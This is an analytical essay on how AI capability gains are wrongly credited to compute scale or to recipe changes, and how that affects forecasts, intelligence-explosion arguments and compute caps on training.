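GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU, and PaLM scored 69.3% with about eight times as much compute. OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-20b scores 80.4% at its lowest reasoning setting and 85.3% at its highest. Epoch AI compared gpt-oss-20b's results with those of earlier GPT models that don't reason, and estimated that the compute needed falls by 2× to 5× a year, or about 40× to 4,000× over the five years between GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b.

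Training compute can't explain a gap between models that used about the same amount, but better pretraining may not explain all of it either. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b to reason before answering, so it uses more compute per answer than its size suggests. Developers had also begun training on the test task by then. *Is GPT-OSS Good?* (2025), an outside evaluation, measured only 69% for gpt-oss-20b, which is still 25 points above GPT-3, and 66% for the larger gpt-oss model. The larger model's lower score suggests a problem with the evaluation's setup, and OpenAI warns that the models need its chat format to perform at their best.

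GPT-5's lead over GPT-4.5 is a similar but weaker case, because outsiders can only estimate the compute for both. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model because doing the same with a model of GPT-4.5's size would have taken too much time or experimental compute.

### When compute did the work

The opposite error, crediting the recipe with gains that came from scale, is also common. For its headline result, XLNet trained on nearly ten times as much text as BERT and four times as many sequences. When it trained on BERT's text with the same batch size and number of steps, its lead on MNLI was 1.8 points instead of 3.2. More text and compute therefore accounted for over 40% of the lead on MNLI, but only about a seventh of the lead on SQuAD 2.0.

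ALBERT, another successor to BERT, is a clearer example. It reuses the same weights in every layer, so it has 30% fewer parameters than the large BERT, yet it scored 89.0 on a version of GLUE where BERT scored 79.8. Clark and colleagues put its training compute at about 160 times BERT's, so comparing parameter counts alone overstates the efficiency of its design. XLNet scored 89.1 with an eighth of ALBERT's compute.

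Gundlach and colleagues argue that the same happened across the field. They estimate that the changes they tested and others from the literature would together reduce the compute needed by a factor of less than 100 at small budgets. They attribute most of the rest of the 22,000-fold gain to two changes that save more at larger scale, applied as compute budgets grew.

### Where scale held up

Some claims about scale hold when the recipe stays fixed. The last stage of RoBERTa's training experiments is one of the cleanest examples, because Liu and colleagues changed only the number of training steps. Five times the compute added 0.9 points on MNLI and 1.7 on SQuAD 2.0.

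PaLM gained more from scale than from UL2R's new training objective on tests of commonsense, question answering and reading comprehension. With UL2R applied at both sizes, going from 62 billion to 540 billion parameters took 8.5 times the compute and raised average accuracy on four commonsense tests from 80.7% to 84.9%. UL2R added 0.2 points at the smaller size and 1.2 at the larger. On question answering and reading comprehension, scale added 5.8 points and UL2R added 1.4 to 2.1. The tasks on which a new objective could replace scale were therefore unusual.

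The two gpt-oss models come from the same developer and share much of their training recipe, but the larger one used about ten times the compute. At the highest reasoning setting, the larger model scored 4.7 points higher on MMLU and 8.6 points higher on graduate-level science questions, but less than a point higher on AIME 2025, where both models scored above 90%.

### The cases together

In the table below, "controlled" means researchers changed the suspected cause and held most other things fixed. "Partly controlled" means something else important also changed, or the result depends on extrapolation. "Observational" means the evidence comes from comparing finished models.

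| Main cause | Case | First credited to | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning and settings | Newer recurrent networks beat the LSTM | Architecture | Controlled |
| Tuning and settings | Improved versions of LoRA | New method | Controlled |
| Tuning and settings | Optimisers twice as fast as AdamW | New method | Controlled |
| Tuning and settings | Diffusion models' lead on repeated text | Objective | Controlled |
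| Tuning and parameter counting | Kaplan's rule favouring larger models over more data | Scale | Controlled |
| Chance or test setup | Many published Transformer changes | Architecture | Controlled |
| Chance or test setup | Many reinforcement learning gains in small models | New method | Controlled |
| Existing ability | Qwen's gains in mathematics | Correct rewards | Controlled |
| Data | Recipe gains from 2019 to 2025, in small runs | Algorithms | Controlled |
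| Objective | ELECTRA matches models with more compute | Scale, as a requirement | Controlled |
| Objective, partly scoring | Diffusion's 16× compute gap | Objective | Controlled |
| Objective and attention | PaLM's sudden gains on some tasks | Scale, as a requirement | Partly controlled |
| Split between parameters and tokens | Chinchilla beats the larger Gopher | Scale, as parameters | Partly controlled |
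| Practice on the test task | The sudden jump on MMLU | Scale, as a requirement | Partly controlled |
| Practice on the test task | Newer models' lead at equal compute | Better methods | Partly controlled |
| Settings, data and compute | XLNet's lead over BERT | Objective | Partly controlled |
| Whole recipe | gpt-oss-20b beats GPT-3 | Scale, as a requirement | Observational |
| Whole recipe | GPT-5 beats GPT-4.5 | Scale, as a requirement | Observational |
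| Whole recipe | DeepSeek V3 beats Llama 2 70B | Scale | Observational |
| Compute | RoBERTa improves with longer training | Scale | Controlled |
| Compute | PaLM improves from 62 to 540 billion parameters | Scale | Partly controlled |
| Compute | gpt-oss improves with ten times the compute | Scale | Partly controlled |
| Compute and two scale-dependent changes | The 22,000-fold gain in efficiency | Many algorithms | Partly controlled |
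| Compute | ALBERT beats BERT with fewer parameters | Architecture | Observational |
| Compute used on a larger model | Minitron 4B's low training compute | Better methods | Observational |

Only eight of the 25 cases involved a gain that was first credited to scale and later found to have another main cause. In five of those eight, the mistake was thinking that scale was required. Mistaken credit to a new method or better algorithms was more common among the 25. This difference may only reflect what researchers can afford to test, since retuning a small baseline costs much less than retraining a frontier model with an old recipe.

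The most common error is comparing a new method with a baseline that uses old or borrowed settings. Another is matching models on one quantity, such as parameters or the amount of text, while their compute differs several-fold. Compute used for another model, such as a teacher, is especially easy to miss.

Claims about scale deserve the most suspicion when they compare models from different years, developers or datasets, because the training recipe usually changes along with the compute budget. A series of models that one developer trained on the same text at several sizes is much better evidence, but the training settings still need to suit each size. Kaplan and colleagues had such a series, but they trained the smallest models badly enough to mislead developers for two years.

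## What misattribution does to capability forecasts

Many forecasts of AI capability project effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better recipes, to predict when it will reach some target. For example, an interactive model from Epoch AI combines projected investment, hardware efficiency and algorithmic progress to estimate when developers could train AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did.

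Misjudging how much progress comes from scale and how much from recipe changes has little effect on forecasts while both trends continue. Suppose compute grows fivefold a year and capability rises by 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, which is roughly the recent pace of each. One forecaster thinks better recipes multiply effective compute by 3 each year, and another thinks they multiply it by 10. If capability follows the logarithm of effective compute, the first concludes that a tenfold increase in effective compute is worth 11.9 points, and the second that it is worth 8.2. Both expect another 14 points next year, but if compute stopped growing, the first would expect 5.7 points a year and the second 8.2.

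### Five years without more compute

The disagreement is much larger with other published rates. Suppose the largest training budget stays fixed for five years while recipes keep improving:

| Assumed improvement in efficiency | Per year | After five years | What the rate measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 7 months | 3.3× | About 380× | Pretraining loss, as compute budgets grew |
| Doubling every 13 months | 1.9× | About 24× | Pretraining loss at a fixed 10^18 FLOPs |
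| 1.57× a year | 1.57× | About 10× | Benchmark scores of small models, at up to 10^19 FLOPs |

Forethought based the two doubling times on the first version of the study by Gundlach and colleagues. The 7-month figure is wrong for a freeze because it includes gains from growing budgets.

Even the 13-month figure depends on the start year. Forethought counts from 2017, when the Transformer appeared, so the whole benefit of replacing the LSTM falls within eight years. But Gundlach and colleagues chose an LSTM that would have been available in 2012. Spread over the 13 years from 2012 to 2025, the same gains would double every 11 months at the frontier and every 21 months at 10^18 FLOPs. At the 21-month rate, five frozen years would give about 7× instead of 24×.

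The study's later revision affects the projection less than the starting date does. The revision lowered the frontier rate for 2012 to 2023 from about 2.2× to 2.1× a year, which reduces a five-year projection from 55× to 41×.

The 1.57× figure comes from Patel and Han's experiments with old and new recipes and datasets. It includes gains from better data, which Gundlach and colleagues did not test, but not gains from the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, because its 2019 baseline was already a Transformer. The three rates use different baselines, budgets and measures of performance, so the ratios between them don't show how much any one cause contributed. None of them covers post-training, which has produced much of the recent progress.

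A forecaster also has to decide whether to expect another change as large as the Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues attribute only 2.6× to scale-invariant changes. If those changes took the same eight years, five more years at that pace would give about another 1.8×.

### Forecasts under slower compute growth

All of these projections treat recipe progress as something that arrives with the calendar. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, so a slowdown in compute may slow recipe progress too. Whitfill and colleagues built this into a forecast of time horizon, the length of software task that a model can complete half the time. Their model has two equations:

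Y = F(A·C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute and A is the efficiency of the recipe, so A·C is effective compute. E is the compute spent on experiments. The exponent λ sets how much additional experiments speed up discovery, and β sets how much harder it becomes to find new improvements as A rises.

Dividing the second equation by A shows that efficiency grows at a rate proportional to E^λ/A^β. That rate can be steady only if A^β rises as fast as E^λ, so in the long run efficiency grows λ/β times as fast as experimental compute, in logarithms. If training and experimental compute grow together, and horizon is a power of effective compute with exponent γ, then

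growth of horizon = γ · (1 + λ/β) · growth of compute

Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the horizon. Anyone who treated λ/β as a separate time trend would have expected a much smaller effect.

Whitfill and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth stays near its past rate until roughly 2028 and then slows. Models would reach a one-month horizon in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80% reliability, the delay to the same milestone would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period.

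The forecast assumes γ is constant. Whitfill and colleagues checked this on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where a single slope explained 91% of the variation in log horizon within each model family and test. Correcting for overtrained models raised this to 95%, but the curves still flattened slightly at the top. With a formula that allows flattening, the delay in reaching a one-week horizon grows from two years to seven.

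They also left out human researchers. By their estimates, including researchers makes little difference, since halving compute growth would then slow the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. They assume that AI labour can't replace experiments, so the model can't show whether automated research would overcome a shortage of compute.

The same equations apply to the five-year freeze. With E fixed and a starting growth rate of g, efficiency after t years is (1 + βgt)^(1/β) times its original level. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that efficiency has grown by about 3.5× a year and cite a value of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. If doubling the experiments doubles the pace of discovery (λ = 1), efficiency after five years is about 7× its original level. If λ = 0.5, it is about 16×. Continued growth of 3.5× a year would have brought it to more than 500×.

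### How fast compute is growing in late 2026

Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute grows fivefold each year, with a 90% interval of 4× to 6×. The uncertainty about the current pace is wider than that interval, because Cunningham and colleagues found little data on the compute of individual models released since 2024.

Part of the growth comes from training runs getting longer, by about 1.4× a year. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, and frontier developers should reach that limit around 2027. Annual growth would then fall from 5× to about 3.6×, unless developers added chips faster.

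Adding chips faster is getting harder. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter was growing 2.5× a year, down from about 6× in 2023. Anthropic and OpenAI have increased their computing power faster than this by taking a larger share of the world's supply. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI expects that within a few years their growth may depend more directly on total production. With AI investment already approaching $1 trillion a year, a large acceleration in production would require dramatic changes to the economy.

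Larger projects also take longer to build. Epoch AI estimates the delays as follows:

| What the developer needs | Investment | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Chips to buy | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new cutting-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

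If growth in training compute slowed from 5× to 2.5× a year, the forecasts would diverge. If recipes kept improving 3× a year, effective compute would grow 7.5× a year instead of 15×, a 26% slowdown in logarithmic terms. Under the model of Whitfill and colleagues, where recipe progress also depends on compute, the slowdown would be 43%.

### Cotra's biological-anchors forecast

Underrating recipe progress produces the opposite error. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published a forecast based on biological anchors, which are estimates of the compute behind natural intelligence. She modelled the chance that the compute needed for transformative AI would be attainable in a given year, as Hadshar explains in a later comparison of forecasts.

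The median date in Cotra's forecast was around 2050. Scott Alexander, a writer who reviewed the forecast, later argued that this may have been more than a decade too late because Cotra had underestimated algorithmic progress. Anson Ho of Epoch AI reports this criticism and puts Cotra's more recent estimate in the 2030s.

The assumed rate of efficiency improvement can move a forecast date by several years. Suppose the target needs 10 billion times as much compute as developers can afford today, and affordable compute triples every year. Developers would reach the target in about 17 years if efficiency doubles every two and a half years, but in about ten and a half years if efficiency triples every year.

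For this kind of forecast, it matters little whether the efficiency gains depend on scale, because the forecast already assumes that budgets will grow. The relevant rate is the one measured at the frontier, and a rate that includes gains from distillation would make the forecast date too early. Ho adds that one of Cotra's reasons for a low rate was that progress on benchmarks may overstate progress on useful tasks, a concern that later work has supported.

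### A software intelligence explosion

How credit is divided between scale and recipe changes matters most in the dispute over a software intelligence explosion, a hypothetical feedback loop in which AI systems automate AI research and use the improvements to do more research without additional hardware.

Suppose each improvement in efficiency lets the same chips do proportionally more research. Research effort then rises with A, and replacing E with A in the earlier equation gives

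dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · A^λ = A^(1+λ−β)

The growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β), so it rises with A if λ is greater than β. The ratio λ/β is called the return to research. Progress keeps accelerating if the ratio is above 1, but if it is below 1, new ideas become harder to find too quickly for the extra researchers to keep up.

Researchers estimate the return on research effort by dividing the logarithm of past efficiency growth by the logarithm of past growth in research effort. Any efficiency gain wrongly credited to research therefore raises the estimate. Cunningham and colleagues use growth of 3× a year for both, which gives a return of 1.

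They then ask how much more productive research must become with each one-point rise on Epoch AI's capabilities index. They take a 1% gain in efficiency to raise capability by about 6.5%, with capability defined as the exponential of the index. The loop sustains itself if

return to research × productivity gain per point × 6.5 > 1

With a return of 1, the threshold is a gain of about 15% per point. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold productivity gain since the company launched its coding agent in early 2025, which works out to about 9% per point over 16 index points. Cunningham and colleagues think even that figure is very likely too high. They conclude that AI progress is not yet in a self-sustaining acceleration, although the gain per point is probably rising.

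That conclusion depends on the rate of recipe progress:

| Efficiency gain per year | Return to research | Productivity gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 10× (Ho's best guess) | 2.1 | 7% |
| 3× | 1.0 | 15% |
| 1.9× (13-month doubling) | 0.58 | 26% |
| 1.57× (small runs) | 0.41 | 37% |

The existing 9% would be enough at 10× a year, but it is far too little at the rates measured with fixed compute. The table makes the crude assumption that the other inputs stay constant. Research effort, for instance, has probably grown faster than 3× lately. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding models had risen 100-fold in six months. Faster growth in effort lowers the return for any given gain in efficiency.

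Ho argues that a best guess of 10× a year for efficiency gains makes an intelligence explosion look more likely, since earlier estimates of the return to research relied on 3×. But Ho also argues that those estimates credited research with gains that came from applying a few methods at larger scale, which makes an explosion look less likely. Ho now considers an explosion less likely than before looking into the evidence, but doesn't think the need for compute rules it out, and would still give roughly a 15% chance to something as extreme as a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency within a year.

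#### Whether fixed hardware would stop the loop

Cunningham and colleagues use a deliberately extreme formula to show how a shortage of training compute could stop better algorithms from improving capability. Capability is min(A, T) · T, where T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 has no effect because the developer lacks the compute to use the better algorithms. Once A reaches T, even enormous discoveries by automated researchers would not raise capability until the developer got more chips.

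However, past methods may have depended on scale because developers were scaling up. They had little reason to look for algorithms that work best on a small budget when next year's budget would be several times larger. Economists call this directed technical change. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an AI system told to improve itself on fixed hardware might find a different kind of method, much as academic laboratories do now. Ho thinks such methods are probably hard to find, since researchers would otherwise have found them already, but accepts that very capable automated researchers might succeed.

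Forethought also argues that scale dependence could make an explosion more likely. If larger budgets open up methods that don't work on smaller ones, the past rate of progress at fixed compute is a poor guide to the rate at a budget nobody has tried. An explosion that began when training runs had reached 10^32 FLOPs might have access to many improvements that don't exist at 10^27. Larger experiments would also make those improvements easier to recognise, because a method whose advantage grows with scale eventually beats even a well-tuned baseline by a wide margin. On this argument, an explosion would still need compute, and its timing would depend on an earlier period of scaling.

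#### If the gains came from data

Better training data doesn't necessarily require a larger training run. Patel and Han note that automated researchers could test many of the past improvements in pretraining data just by training on different versions and comparing the results. Data progress might therefore speed up a lot once AI does the research. Ho suggests that better reinforcement learning environments might even be enough to start an explosion.

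The limited supply of web text has the opposite effect, since developers can improve a fixed stock only so far by selecting from it. For Patel and Han, a crucial open question is how well model-written text can extend that stock. They also point out that so much of the progress in the last two years has come from reinforcement learning that a slowdown in pretraining might not determine the overall pace.

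Cunningham and colleagues think that filtering pretraining text is probably a one-time gain, whereas companies can keep producing data for post-training and may be able to automate that work. If so, the next few years could bring fast progress on tasks where a computer can check the answer and slower progress elsewhere. Fast progress on checkable tasks might be enough to accelerate AI research itself.

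#### Signs of acceleration in 2026

Forecasters already have to decide what caused a recent acceleration. When Anthropic's Mythos model seemed to be ahead of the trend, Todd warned in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was a single data point. The jump could have come from an unusually large increase in training compute, which Anthropic might not be able to sustain.

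METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, investigated Anthropic from inside the company. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. This result fits poorly with a model in which capability growth can accelerate only if compute growth does.

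The size of the acceleration is uncertain. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1× to 2.9× depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and including models from other developers lowered the estimate to 1.4×. Outsiders also can't check most of the argument, because METR states in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative.

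Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, interprets the findings to mean that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who now works at METR but did not work on the assessment, adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

The dispute is over whether this speedup compounds. A doubling of pace could come from a single large improvement in tools, after which progress continues at the new speed. Anthropic's hardware was also growing at the time, so the doubling doesn't show what the same AI assistance would achieve with a fixed number of chips. Some evidence suggests that returns can fall quickly. In an experiment that Cunningham and colleagues describe, AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found cheap improvements at first,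 but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run, while spending on human researchers kept producing gains for longer.

### Caps on training compute

Some proposals for limiting dangerous AI would cap the size of training runs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Forethought discusses, recommends a maximum of 10^24 FLOPs. It notes that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, so a fixed cap would allow more capable models every year. It therefore also recommends restricting research on algorithms, which it acknowledges would be controversial.

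How quickly the cap loses force depends on the same uncertain rate. Training Grok 4 took about 500 times the proposed limit. A developer who obeyed the cap could match that run after:

| Fall in required compute per year | Years until the capped run catches up |
|---|---|
| 10× | 2.7 |
| 3× | 5.7 |
| 1.9× (13-month doubling) | 9.7 |
| 1.57× (small runs) | 13.8 |

Forethought argues that scale dependence makes the lower rows more plausible. A cap would then last longer than its supporters expect, and the case for restricting research would be weaker. Gundlach and colleagues also expect that limits on compute could slow algorithmic progress substantially, because researchers may need large experiments to recognise the best methods.

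The lower rows are still risky to rely on. Researchers measured those rates at 10^18 and 10^19 FLOPs, so the rates may not apply at 10^24, where larger gains could remain. A cap would also give every developer a stronger reason than they have had so far to look for methods that work within it.

Larger models trained before the cap took effect are a more immediate problem, because a capped developer could train on their output. At Scher's median rate for catching up, 16× a year, that developer would match the Grok 4 run in a little over two years. A late cap would therefore do more to hold back new capabilities than to stop existing ones from spreading.

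The reverse policy is to let compute grow while slowing algorithmic progress. Forethought cites *AI 2040*, a proposal that would do this while raising the largest training runs from 10^26 FLOPs to 10^32 by 2035. Algorithmic progress is harder to slow when a method's benefit grows with scale. A method whose advantage grew as fast as the Transformer's fitted advantage over the LSTM would become 100 to 200 times more valuable over that millionfold increase in compute. Developers could get that gain from a method they already had. If they had missed the method, even a clumsy version would stand out in their experiments.
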